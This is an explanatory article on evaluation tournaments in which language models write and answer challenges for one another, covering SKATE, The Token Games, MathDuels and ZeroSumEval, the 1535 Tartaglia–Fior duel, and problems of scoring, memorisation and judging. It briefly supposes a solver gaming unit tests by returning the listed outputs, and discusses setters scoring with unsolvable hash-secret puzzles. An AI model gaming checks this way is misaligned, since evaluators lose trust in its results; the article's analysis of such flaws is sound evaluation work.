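# Ranking language models by tournament with challenges they set for each other

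## What is a tournament in which language models test each other?

A tournament of this kind compares language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models write questions for one another and try to answer the ones they receive. A computer program marks the answers, and a statistical formula turns the marks into a ranking. People set the rules but write none of the questions. Several research groups published such tournaments in 2025 and 2026. The best-known claim comes from one of the smaller tournaments. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) reported that questions from weaker models were enough to rank stronger ones.

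### Why fixed tests wear out

Most comparisons of language models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. Benchmarks work while scores differ widely, but once several models answer nearly everything, the remaining differences come down to one or two questions and may be luck. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that mathematics benchmarks now saturate faster than people can write new problems. GSM8K and MATH, which were standard a few years ago, no longer separate the leading models, and models already do well on newly released competition papers.

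Even the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, was useful for only a short time. Epoch released the first 300 problems in November 2024, after recruiting more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved under 2 per cent of them. Scores rose so quickly that Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, on 11 July 2025. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into a question that a program could mark. The best score at launch was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

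The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and dropped seven, which left 43. The faulty problems had presumably held some scores down, but at most nineteen of the original fifty were faulty, too few to explain a rise from about three solved problems to nearly all. The 97.6 per cent is also OpenAI's own figure, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch considers the tier saturated on different grounds, namely that every problem in it has now been solved by at least one AI system.

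Tier 4 also ranked models poorly when it was new. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave the best score in July 2025 as 6.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored zero. Those three were tied, just as they would have been if they had all scored 100. The next record described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* was 13 per cent, by GPT-5 Pro, which led the runner-up by one problem, a gap Epoch did not consider statistically significant. Later there were clear gaps between models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the corrected set and GPT-5.5 about 75. Within months of that result, the best scores were close to 100 per cent.

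Harder questions do exist. Epoch has since added a set of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68. But questions at the right level for current models are scarce, and paying people to write them is expensive. Henniger and Poesia (2026) note in *The Token Games* that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, offered a prize pool of $500,000 to attract good ones. Their tournament of 18 models cost about $2,400, roughly 200 times less, and needed no human question-writers. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, because an exam can be reused, while a tournament needs fresh rounds whenever a new model arrives.

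### The duel of 1535

Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy competed by setting each other problems, so two experts could be compared without a third person to write the exam. A university teacher's reappointment and pay could depend on these contests, as Katscher (2006) explains in *Who Is Tartaglia Really?*. In early 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of practical arithmetic in Venice. Each man wrote thirty problems and left them under seal with a notary. They had forty or fifty days, and whoever solved more of the other's problems would win. The stakes were reputation and a tavern dinner for every unsolved problem, according to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems in about two hours, while Fior solved none of his.

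Fior's problems all led to cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q. One was to find a number that makes six when its cube root is added to it. Another was about a merchant who sells a sapphire for 500 ducats at a profit equal to the cube root of his capital. Fior had learned a secret method for such equations from his teacher, Scipione del Ferro, though according to the standard treatise of the day, no general rule existed. In MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a collection of the participants' own words, Tartaglia explains that he found the rule for himself only eight days before the date fixed for collecting the problems. He says his own thirty problems were each of a different kind. Much of the detail comes from Tartaglia, who was not a neutral witness, but nobody seems to dispute the result.

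Both Xu and colleagues and Henniger and Poesia take the mathematical duel as their model, and Henniger and Poesia explain why. Spectators could confirm that a solution was correct without following the reasoning that led to it. There was no maximum score, because a better mathematician could always pose a harder problem. Famous old problems were of little use against an opponent who had read the literature. Custom also barred contestants from posing problems they could not solve themselves, which kept the lists from filling with hopeless questions.

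The contest also had a flaw, because Fior's thirty problems all depended on the same rule. Once Tartaglia knew the rule, he could solve all thirty, so his score gave far less information than thirty unrelated successes would have. A tournament of language models can go wrong in the same way if a model keeps asking variants of one question.

### Roles and terms

In the modern versions, language models take the places of Fior and Tartaglia. The **setter** writes a challenge, and the **solver** tries to answer it. Most models do both in turn. The **model pool** is the set of models that take part. A rating has meaning only relative to the pool, just as first place in a chess club depends on who belongs to it.

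A **verifiable challenge** is a task whose answers a program can mark right or wrong without a judge's opinion. One example is asking what a short program prints, because a computer can run the program and compare the output with the solver's answer. A request for a moving poem, an example from Gould and colleagues, is not verifiable because readers will differ about what moves them. In the challenges Henniger and Poesia use, the setter writes a function that returns true or false, and the solver must find an input that makes it return true. The marking program runs the function on the solver's input, so it needs no stored answer and accepts any input that works, including one the setter never thought of.

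### What it means for weaker models to rank stronger ones

In these tournaments, language models write questions for each other to answer. A weaker model might write short programs and ask two stronger models to predict their output. A computer runs each program to find the true output, and if one model is right clearly more often than the other, it ranks higher. The weaker model doesn't grade the answers. There would be little reason to trust its grades, because it could miss errors and mark correct steps wrong, like a person marking the work of a much better mathematician. In principle, the weaker model need not even know the right answer to its own question, although some tournaments require that it does.

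SKATE tested whether weaker models can tell stronger ones apart. Four weaker models wrote the questions, and two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered them but wrote none. The challenge for a weaker model is to find questions that one strong model gets right and another gets wrong, because strong models tie if all the questions are easy for them.

The quarrel that followed the duel of 1535 is a human example. In January 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, obtained Fior's thirty problems through a bookseller. He kept pressing Tartaglia for the rule until Tartaglia gave it to him in March, which suggests that Cardano could not solve the problems unaided. Fior had lost his own contest thirty to nil and had learned his method from someone else, but his problems still separated two better mathematicians. Anyone could check a solution by arithmetic,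 so Fior's opinion of either man did not affect the result. The ranking would have been narrow, however, because the problems covered only one type of equation. By 1545, as Katscher relates, Cardano had published solutions to all thirteen types of cubic.

Gould and colleagues connect their result to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems stronger than their supervisors. They suggest that weaker models could use such tests to measure stronger models and choose which of them to teach.

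### Voting arenas and fixed games

Other evaluations also set models against each other, and newspapers and leaderboards tend to present them all as a list of names with ratings. In Chatbot Arena, the most familiar of these, a user types a request, two models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. Some evaluations replace the user with another language model as judge. The requests stay fresh and can concern anything, including essays and advice that no program could mark, but the result depends on the judge's taste. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that human and model judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers.

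Their own alternative is a platform on which models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. The rules determine the winner, so nobody votes, and the task becomes harder as the opponents improve. Tournaments in which models write the questions share these features, but here people choose the game, so a model that is unusually strong at something else cannot show it. In the chess event, where each pair of models played forty games, Gemini 3 Flash Preview earned a rating of 1297 and Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 236, on a scale where a lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins in eleven games. Few people would read this gap in chess as a measure of how the two models compare in general.

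A tournament with model-written challenges is meant to combine the open subject matter of the voting arena with the objective result of the chess game, but not all fully succeed. In MathDuels, a program compares each solver's answer with the setter's. If any differ, another language model decides whether the problem is sound and which answer is correct. The results for those problems therefore depend on a judge's opinion, even if the question has a definite mathematical answer.

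### A short history

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to use pairwise comparisons to place items on a common scale when people can say only which of two is greater. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that gives each competitor one strength and calculates the chance of a win from both competitors' strengths. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, developed the rating system that American chess adopted in 1960. Chatbot Arena applied this type of rating to language models in 2023, using users' votes as the results. ZeroSumEval, in March 2025, had models compete directly in seven types of game designed by people. SKATE followed in August 2025 with six models that wrote all the questions themselves. The tournaments of 2026 are larger. The Token Games, first published in February, pairs 18 models in duels over programming puzzles, and MathDuels, from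 April, has 19 models attempt one another's mathematics problems.

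## What makes a challenge able to tell two models apart?

A question helps to rank two models only if one of them does better on it than the other, and the result is useful only if the difference comes from the ability under test. Many questions fail to meet one of these conditions. Some are too easy or too hard for every model in the pool, some are ambiguous or have no answer, and some are easier for a model that has already seen the answer.

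### Some models must succeed where others fail

A **discriminating question** is one that some models in the pool answer correctly and others do not. To find such questions in SKATE, Gould and colleagues asked each model every question many times. Each time, the model chose between four options in a new order: the right answer and three wrong ones, newly drawn from nine that the setter had written. The share of attempts that a model gets right is its **p(correct)** for that question.

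Gould and colleagues plotted how much p(correct) varied among the six models on each question, and they give four examples. All six models scored 1.0 on one question and 0 on another, so neither helps to rank them. On a third, more useful question, Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.45 and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 0.54, while the other four models scored 0.9 or more, for a variance of about 0.05. On the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.0 and the other four scored 0.05, for a variance of about 0.20. The maximum variance for six such scores is 0.25.

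The four scores of 0.05 are well below the 0.25 or so expected from random guessing among four options, so something in the question probably led those models away from the right answer. The result also conflicts with the final ranking, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the four, finished above Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single question that separates two models can therefore rank them in the wrong order, so a tournament needs many such questions.

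Challenges that tell two models apart are hard to write. In MathDuels every setter had to revise its problems to make them more difficult, yet Xu and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the valid problems were solved by every model. One of these, by Claude Opus 4.6, was about the order in which kings, queens and jacks appear in a shuffled pack of cards. It was easier than it sounds because it follows a standard pattern in probability that every model knew.

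### The answer must exist, and a program must be able to check it

In **code-output prediction**, the task that SKATE uses, the solver states what a short program prints, without running it. This works only if the program prints the same thing every time. SKATE's instructions to setters forbid randomness, but the validity check that Gould and colleagues describe only tests whether the program runs without error. A program that prints a Python set of words would pass, but Python may order the words differently on the next run, so a solver could give a reasonable answer and still lose the point.

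Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem in mathematics. In MathDuels, GPT-5.2 asked how many ways there are to colour the corners of a regular twelve-sided polygon under certain restrictions, and specified that two colourings count as one if a rotation or reflection turns the first into the second. Without that condition, solvers would differ in how they read the problem, and two answers would be defensible. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a score for questions that skilled people answer and computers miss. The score is lower when the skilled people disagree, since the wording may be at fault. The language model that reviews disputed problems in MathDuels threw out 11 of 570, but a faulty problem that survives such a review looks just like a hard one.

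Some clear questions have no answer. In The Token Games, Grok 4.20 set a puzzle asking for a number x that equals zero and makes 1/x negative. The intended answer was negative zero, which exists in computer arithmetic, but Python raises an error whenever a program divides by zero. No input works, so every solver would have failed.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a challenge has an answer. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the format that The Token Games uses, and one of its 397 problems is based on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. A solution to the puzzle is a loop other than the known one. A computer could check a proposed loop quickly, but most mathematicians believe no such loop exists.

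### Memorised answers and repeated questions

A model can answer a difficult question by remembering the answer. GPT-5.5 disguised the header of the first Bitcoin block as a puzzle and asked for the number that completes it. Finding that number by search could take more than four billion attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 simply replied 2083236893, the value Bitcoin's inventor used. Henniger and Poesia conclude that such puzzles are usually a poor strategy, because other models may have memorised the answer too. A memorised question can still separate two models if only one remembers the answer, but then it measures recall.

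Repetition also wastes questions, as when one rule solved all thirty of Fior's problems. To prevent this, SKATE uses a separate OpenAI model to convert the text of each question into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. The tournament rejects a question whose list is too close to that of an earlier question by the same setter. Gould and colleagues chose the cut-off by inspecting 2,977 questions. One group that fell below it contained programs in which a function calls itself repeatedly while changing a variable defined outside it.

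This test compares a question only with earlier ones from the same setter, so two setters can ask nearly the same thing. It also compares texts, so it can miss two programs that look different but depend on the same quirk of Python. Gould and colleagues accept that the rule removes near-duplicates without guaranteeing variety. The Token Games relies only on an instruction to setters not to repeat earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash used bit manipulation (operating on the ones and zeros of a number) in 80.7 per cent of its puzzles. The topic is broad, so these puzzles need not be copies of each other, but they probably provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

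### Where the right answer comes from

Challenge formats differ in who or what determines the right answer, and so in what the setter has to know. Gould and colleagues used only the first format in the table below and suggest the last two as extensions. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

| Task | What the setter writes | How the marking works | What can go wrong |
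|---|---|---|---|
| Code-output prediction | A program and nine wrong options | A computer runs the program to get the answer | The output changes from run to run |
| Programming puzzle | A function that returns true or false, and an input that makes it return true | A computer runs the function on the solver's input | The setter's own input fails, or a trivial input works |
| Mathematics problem | A problem and its answer | A program compares the two answers | The setter's answer is wrong |
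| Lean proof | A theorem | Lean checks the solver's proof | The theorem is false |
| Unit tests | Inputs, each with the output it should produce | A computer runs the solver's program on the inputs | The tests contain errors, or a bad program passes them |

Code-output prediction requires the least knowledge from the setter. Claude Haiku 3.5 never wrote a question that it could answer more than 55 per cent of the time, but it still took part in SKATE as a setter, and its questions counted because a computer supplied the answers. The setter's choice of wrong options does have some effect on difficulty, since a solver can rule out implausible ones without following the program.

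Programming puzzles require much more of the setter, which has to produce a working solution before the opponent sees the puzzle. In The Token Games, 28.2 per cent of all proposals failed at this point, as did 95 per cent of Qwen3-Coder's. The requirement keeps out impossible puzzles such as Grok's, but it also discards good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for large whole numbers u and v such that u² − 61v² = 1, a problem that Fermat posed in 1657. The puzzle was valid, because the equation has infinitely many solutions. Gemini recalled the theory correctly but made a mistake in a long multiplication and lost the round.

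In mathematics, a wrong answer from the setter can go unnoticed until solvers disagree with it. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. On a clock face, this means that any two chosen hours are at least three apart. Kimi's answer was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 of the 19 models found. All 16 would have lost the point if the reviewing model had not corrected the answer key.

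A model that sets a Lean challenge has to state a theorem but doesn't have to prove it, so the theorem may be false. Gould and colleagues suggest that a tournament could accept only theorems the setter has already proved, which would make Lean tasks similar to programming puzzles. Their example theorem states that if two natural numbers divide each other, they are equal. GPT-5 offered a proof, and Lean rejected it. The theorem is true, even for zero, so the error was in the proof.

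A setter that writes unit tests has to work out each expected output itself, and one mistake can make the task impossible. In an example from Gould and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote tests for a function that pads or shortens text to a given width, and GPT-5 passed them all. A solver that sees all the tests could cheat by just returning the listed outputs, so Gould and colleagues propose that the setter keep some tests hidden.

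### Difficulty of the wrong kind

Even a valid and fresh question can be hard for an irrelevant reason. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by the abilities and knowledge they require, and keeps three "extraneous" sources of difficulty separate: how unusual a task is, how much of it there is, and how hard the answer is to guess. In MathDuels, MiniMax M2.7 generated a question about whether a certain function is continuous at a point, with 1 or 0 as the answer, so a solver guessing at random would be right half the time.

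The Token Games has examples of both undeserved failure and undeserved success. Gemini 3.1 Pro's challenge was to write code that produces its own text, using only a few permitted characters. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution but lost the round because it wrapped the solution in code formatting marks. In another duel, DeepSeek V3.2's challenge was to find a number that stays the same under an encryption-like calculation. The intended answer was 233341700023, but GPT-5.5 answered 1, which also works. Schuster and colleagues automatically test their puzzles for trivial solutions such as small integers and common strings, and that test would have caught this one.

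Technical vocabulary is a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.2's polygon question is two sentences long and uses no advanced terms, but only 11 of 19 models solved it. GPT-5.2 also set a question on a specialised topic in topology, which looks much harder, yet 17 of the 19 solved it. Xu and colleagues explain that a solver who recognises the topological tools can solve that question fairly directly, whereas nothing in the polygon question indicates which method to use. A tournament meant to measure mathematical reasoning needs more questions like the polygon one.

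### Puzzles that hide a secret

A setter can make a puzzle hard by starting from the answer. For example, it can multiply two primes, say 1,009 and 2,003, and ask for a factor of 2,021,027. With primes of thirty or more digits, the multiplication is still easy, but finding the factors takes specialised algorithms. A setter can also choose a secret text, compute its hash, and ask for the text. A hash is a short code that any program can calculate from the text but that nobody knows how to reverse. A function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse is called a one-way function. Many functions seem to be one-way, but *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) points out that nobody has proved that any of them is.

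Puzzles of this type were among the hardest in The Token Games. After the duels, Henniger and Poesia gave the valid puzzles to three other solvers. They solved 36 per cent of the puzzles involving HMAC, a method of hashing with a secret key, and 45 per cent of those on cryptography in general, but 94 per cent of those about the digits of numbers. The strongest setters used hashes and ciphers most.

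Such puzzles arguably shouldn't count as tests of reasoning. If the secret is a random string, the solver lacks information that reasoning can't supply. Every solver fails, so the puzzle doesn't help to rank them, but in a duel the setter still gets a point. GPT-5.4, which often used hashing, wrote 670 valid puzzles. For 99 of them, neither its opponent nor GPT-5.4 itself, trying later without its notes, found a solution. Henniger and Poesia take unsolved puzzles like these as a sign of real difficulty, but random secrets would produce the same pattern.

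Many of these puzzles can't have been pure secrets, though, because solvers cracked a good share of them. GPT-5.5 hid a text in the prime factors of a huge integer, scrambled its letters, and required the text to have a particular hash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 undid each step and recognised the hash from a published internet standard, which took some reasoning as well as memory. The setters also seem to have worked without running code. Computing a modern hash by hand takes thousands of exact steps, so they would have had trouble planting a truly random secret and may often have used published examples instead. GPT-5.5, whose most common topic was cryptography, solved 96 per cent of its own valid puzzles again without its notes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a model might well come up with the same secret twice.

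A useful puzzle gives the solver a way to reach the answer from its text and general knowledge, without relying on luck. GPT-5.4 once hid a factoring problem in six lines of code, and Grok 4.20 failed to solve it. The hidden factor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, a famous prime that a well-read solver might have tried. The "cryptography" category includes both puzzles like this one and hopeless ones, so the 45 per cent shows that the category is hard but not how much of the difficulty comes from reasoning. A tournament could reduce this uncertainty by accepting only puzzles for which the setter can describe a solution method that starts from the text alone.

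### What happens when models can run code

Code-output prediction cannot distinguish between capable models if they have a tool for running programs. The question includes the program, so the solver only has to run it, and every capable model would score close to 1.0. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that models with such tools "trivially solve" their tasks. The tournament therefore has to switch the tools off, and its ranking applies to models working without them, although people who use models for programming usually leave them on.

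Programming puzzles hold up better because the function checks an answer without revealing how to find one, but a tool still changes which puzzles are difficult. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a small encryption puzzle with about a million possible answers and got its own solution wrong, though a computer could try them all within seconds. One of Schuster and colleagues' puzzles asks for a factor of a 60-digit number, which even a computer can't find by simple trial and error. The solver has to know and program a suitable algorithm, which is a reasonable thing to test. Code execution made only a modest difference to solvers in MathDuels, where few problems depended on heavy calculation. When a challenge uses Lean proofs or unit tests, a solver that has the checker can correct its errors before submitting, as GPT-5 could have done with its faulty proof.

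Tools help setters too. A setter that can run code would no longer lose rounds to multiplication mistakes, but it could also generate a random string, hash it and create a challenge around a secret that no reasoning can recover. Rules against hidden information therefore become more important once setters have tools.

### Can code-output prediction stand in for other tasks?

Gould and colleagues claim that code-output prediction, though it looks narrow, can test many kinds of ability, because computational tasks can be written as programs. One of their examples is a one-line program that counts the letter r in "strawberry", a task that early language models often got wrong. Others work out whether a player can win at Connect Four in one move, or which faces of a die point up and left after two turns.

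Some of these translations preserve the original problem well. In one, the task is to count the routes from the corner (0,0) of a grid to (6,6), moving only right or up and avoiding (3,3). A program can count them by trying every route, while a solver who understands the question can calculate that 400 of the 924 possible routes pass through (3,3), leaving 524. Other translations add work. One program prints every pair of whole numbers between −100 and 100 for which x² − 5y² = 44. To predict the output, a solver has to list all 28 pairs in the order the program finds them. In both cases the solver must also read Python, so a model that is good at mathematics but poor at code would look worse than it is.

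Code-output prediction also cannot test knowledge of facts, because the program would have to contain the answer. A program that prints the capital of Australia, for example, has to include the word "Canberra". Nor can it use problems that a computer cannot solve quickly. A programming puzzle can ask for the factors of a very large number, because the computer only has to check them, but in code-output prediction the computer would have to find them. Other problems suit code-output prediction better than puzzles. Schuster and colleagues name the probability of rolling a total of 350 with 100 dice as a poor subject for a puzzle, but a program can compute and print it. Neither format suits essays or advice.

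The larger problem for the claim is that setters in the tournament, when free to choose, concentrated on algorithms and programming, as Gould and colleagues report. GPT-5, which did not take part, produced most of the varied examples. Two of these would have broken the tournament's rules, because a chess question needs an external library and a question about whether a path connects two points prints True or False, which the instructions forbid. The instructions also told setters to target a specific feature of Python, which is unlikely to have encouraged questions about dice or board games. Gould and colleagues say that different instructions would produce other kinds of question, which is plausible, but they did not test it. SKATE's published ranking therefore mainly measures how well six models trace short Python programs without running them.

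## How do duels differ from a shared pool of questions?

In a duel, two models take turns as setter and solver, and only the opponent answers each question. In a shared pool, every model writes a batch of questions and answers everyone else's. The Token Games uses duels, while MathDuels, despite its name, uses a shared pool. Fior and Tartaglia's contest fits both designs because it had only two contestants, but with 18 or 19 models the two designs give different evidence.

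### Setters that must answer their own questions

Two of the seven games in *ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025) already had one model write a challenge for another. In MathQuiz, the setter writes a mathematics question and the solver tries to answer it. In PyJail, the setter writes a short Python program, called a jail, that hides a secret text, called the flag. The solver gets several attempts to find an input that reveals the flag.

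A setter could easily win such games by asking a question that has no answer, so both games begin with a two-step check. In MathQuiz, the program running the game picks a whole number up to 1,000 and asks the setter for a question with that answer. It then removes the number from the setter's instructions and asks the setter to answer its own question. The solver receives the question only if the setter arrives at the same number. If the setter fails, the solver wins automatically.

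*ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, reported the main results a month later. In one game the target number was 439, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that is one more than a multiple of 6 and five more than a multiple of 7. The numbers that meet both conditions are 42 apart (19, 61, 103 and so on), and the first one above 400 is 439, which is prime. Claude then solved the problem without seeing the target, but Llama 3.1 405B, the solver, failed after several attempts.

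A setter that guessed at random would pass this check once in a thousand tries. It could also pass with a faulty question if it made the same mistake in both steps, so passing is good evidence, but not proof, that a MathQuiz question is sound. In PyJail, a setter that retrieves the flag proves that the flag can be reached.

Khan and colleagues ran more than 7,000 games with 13 models. In MathQuiz, solvers gave a wrong answer in under 10 per cent of games, because setters rarely produced a question that was both valid and hard. The problem was worse in PyJail, where models broke out of their own jails less than 2 per cent of the time, so solvers hardly ever got a turn.

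### Scoring a duel

The Token Games has a more lenient check, because the setter submits its puzzle and solution together. If the solution fails, the opponent gets a point. If it works, the opponent tries the puzzle. The setter gets a point if the opponent fails, and nobody scores if the opponent succeeds. The model with more points after the last round wins the duel, and equal scores mean a draw.

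Examples from Henniger and Poesia show all three outcomes. GPT-5.5 built a puzzle on elliptic curves, a tool of modern cryptography, but got one digit wrong in a 64-digit constant that it wrote from memory, so Claude Haiku 4.5 gained a point without solving anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for a text made only of letters that produces itself when Python evaluates it. The answer is "x", because the puzzle stores the solver's text under that name. GPT-4o missed this, so Gemini scored. Claude Opus 4.8 asked for a very large number that is both a perfect square and a sum of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n. GPT-5.4 found 2,507,180,834,294,496,361, so neither model scored.

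The setter can build a puzzle backwards from its solution, which the MathQuiz check in ZeroSumEval is designed to prevent. When the models later retried their own accepted puzzles without their notes, they solved 90 per cent, so about a tenth would have failed a similar check. Those would include puzzles that hide a random secret, but also some fair puzzles that the setter solved only once.

### Most points come from setters' mistakes

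The first version of The Token Games, in February 2026, had ten models. The later revision has 18 entries because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each took part twice, once with a lower reasoning effort setting. This setting limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Each pair of entries played six duels of 14 rounds, with each side opening three, for a total of 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles.

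The setter's own solution failed for 28.2 per cent of puzzles and opponents solved another 55.6 per cent, so setters won only 16.3 per cent of rounds. The table shows how these shares varied among some of the models. The first three columns of figures divide each model's 714 puzzles by outcome, and the last gives the model's success rate on its opponents' valid puzzles.

| Model | Own solution wrong | Opponent solved it | Opponent failed | Success as solver |
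|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% | 33.5% | 60.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 52.1% | 38.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 66.4% | 24.1% | 9.5% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5% | 55.7% | 33.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 95.0% | 1.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 95.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| All 18 entries | 28.2% | 55.6% | 16.3% | 77.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 set puzzles that were too easy. It nearly always solved them, but so did its opponents. GPT-5.5 at low effort set puzzles that were too hard for it and got most of them wrong, though its few valid puzzles were harder than average. Only GPT-5.4 won more than half of its rounds as setter.

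In a duel, solving an opponent's puzzle stops the opponent from scoring but earns no points. Opponents gained 3,621 points from setters' wrong solutions, while setters gained 2,090 by writing puzzles that their opponents could not solve. Nearly two-thirds of all points therefore came from setters' own errors, and five weak or hasty setters made about two-thirds of those errors.

The duel ranking therefore mainly reflects how well models set challenges. Henniger and Poesia calculated separate ratings for duels, setting and solving, and compared each with five outside benchmarks. On four of the benchmarks, the duel and setting ratings have the same rank correlation to three decimal places, which is very unlikely unless the two orders are nearly identical. The solving ratings are a better guide to which model is best at solving problems.

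### One pool for all models

In MathDuels, each of 19 entries wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas such as algebra and statistics. The model first wrote itself instructions for composing a hard problem in a given area, then followed them to produce a problem with an answer, and finally revised the problem to make it harder. The other 18 entries attempted each problem, which gave 10,062 attempts at the 559 valid problems.

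Xu and colleagues tested what each stage contributes by having the four strongest setters write problems with one, two or all three stages, collecting 432 attempts in each condition. Solvers got 5.1 per cent wrong when the setter wrote a problem directly, 9.5 per cent when it first wrote its own instructions, and 25.0 per cent when it also revised the problem. The rise is too large to be explained by faulty problems, since the main tournament used the full procedure and excluded only 11 of its 570 problems. Weaker setters, which the experiment did not cover, may gain less from revising.

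Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with solvers that could run code, and the error rates fell to 3.0, 6.9 and 21.1 per cent. When setters could run code too, solvers made 84 errors, which Xu and colleagues report as 21.8 per cent. There were presumably fewer attempts in that condition, since 84 out of 432 would be 19.4 per cent. By either figure, access to code did not help setters write harder problems.

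The best setters hid the method needed to solve their problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many groups (a type of algebraic structure) have 2,024 elements and meet a condition on their elements of odd order. A solver has to work out what the condition implies before it can start counting, and only 8 of the 19 models reached the answer, 15. By contrast, Grok 4.20 set an algebra problem that takes two standard formulas and one multiplication, and all 19 solved it.

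### A contestant as referee

GPT-5.4, which was also a contestant, judges disputed problems in MathDuels. When judging, it receives the setter's answer and the solvers' answers and reasoning.

The referee judges some of its own answers. A model that reasoned its way to a wrong answer as a solver may well find the same reasoning convincing as a referee. It would then get credit for an error, and the models with the right answer would lose credit. GPT-5.4 finished as the best solver, so this doubt applies most to its ranking.

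To test the referee, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 414 problems again. It and the referee agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5 per cent of cases. Where both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4 per cent of the time, differing on only two problems. A check by hand showed that each model was wrong on one. When each model judged the problem it had missed three times and the majority decided, both reached the right answer.

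The 97.5 per cent agreement on exclusions is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5.4 excluded about 2 per cent of problems in the main tournament. If it excluded the same share of the 414 problems, a referee that accepted every problem would agree with it 98 per cent of the time. The two models could therefore have reached 97.5 per cent while agreeing on very few of the faulty problems.

The agreement on answers is more reassuring. Gemini was also a contestant, so if each model favoured its own answers, the two would disagree whenever their answers as solvers differed. A large bias of this kind therefore seems unlikely. However, this test would miss errors that both models share, and it does not include a model from outside the tournament or a mathematician's review of a random sample. The Token Games needs no referee, because the marking program runs each puzzle.

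### Are setting and solving separate skills?

Xu and colleagues conclude that setting and solving problems are partly separate skills, since GPT-5.4 was the best solver in MathDuels but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best setter. Other models solved an average of 62.9 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems, the lowest figure for any setter. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first in the overall rating, which weights the two roles equally. The differences between roles are larger further down the list. Grok 4.20 was seventh as a solver and last as a setter, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was last as a solver and eighth as a setter.

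In The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia report a strong rank correlation, 0.81, between models' success at setting challenges and their success at solving them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. The ratings Xu and colleagues publish give a rank correlation of about 0.6. Each tournament had fewer than twenty entries, so chance could explain the difference.

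The rules probably account for some of it as well. In The Token Games, a setter that can't solve its own puzzle usually loses a point, so the setting score partly measures solving. In MathDuels, a sound problem still counts towards the setter's rating when the setter's own answer is wrong, as happened with Kimi K2.5's question about subsets. Xu and colleagues limit the credit for such problems to the average difficulty of those the setter answered correctly, so that a setter can't benefit from hard problems with wrong answers.

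Both tournaments also suggest that how well a model sets problems depends heavily on reasoning effort. When GPT-5.5 worked at low effort in The Token Games, its success as a solver fell from 97.6 to 89.3 per cent, while the share of its puzzles with a wrong solution rose from 9.7 to 66.4 per cent. GPT-5.2, at its default setting in the first version of The Token Games, failed on 88 of its own 90 puzzles, but at high effort in MathDuels it was the third-best setter. The tasks were different too, so effort may not explain everything, but different tournaments can clearly give different measures of a model's ability to set problems.

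The top two setters also swapped places between the tournaments. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.4 in mathematics, but with programming puzzles GPT-5.4 won 60.4 per cent of its rounds as setter, compared with 33.8 per cent for Gemini. GPT-5.4's figure may be partly due to puzzles with hidden secrets, which it could not use in the same way in a mathematics problem.

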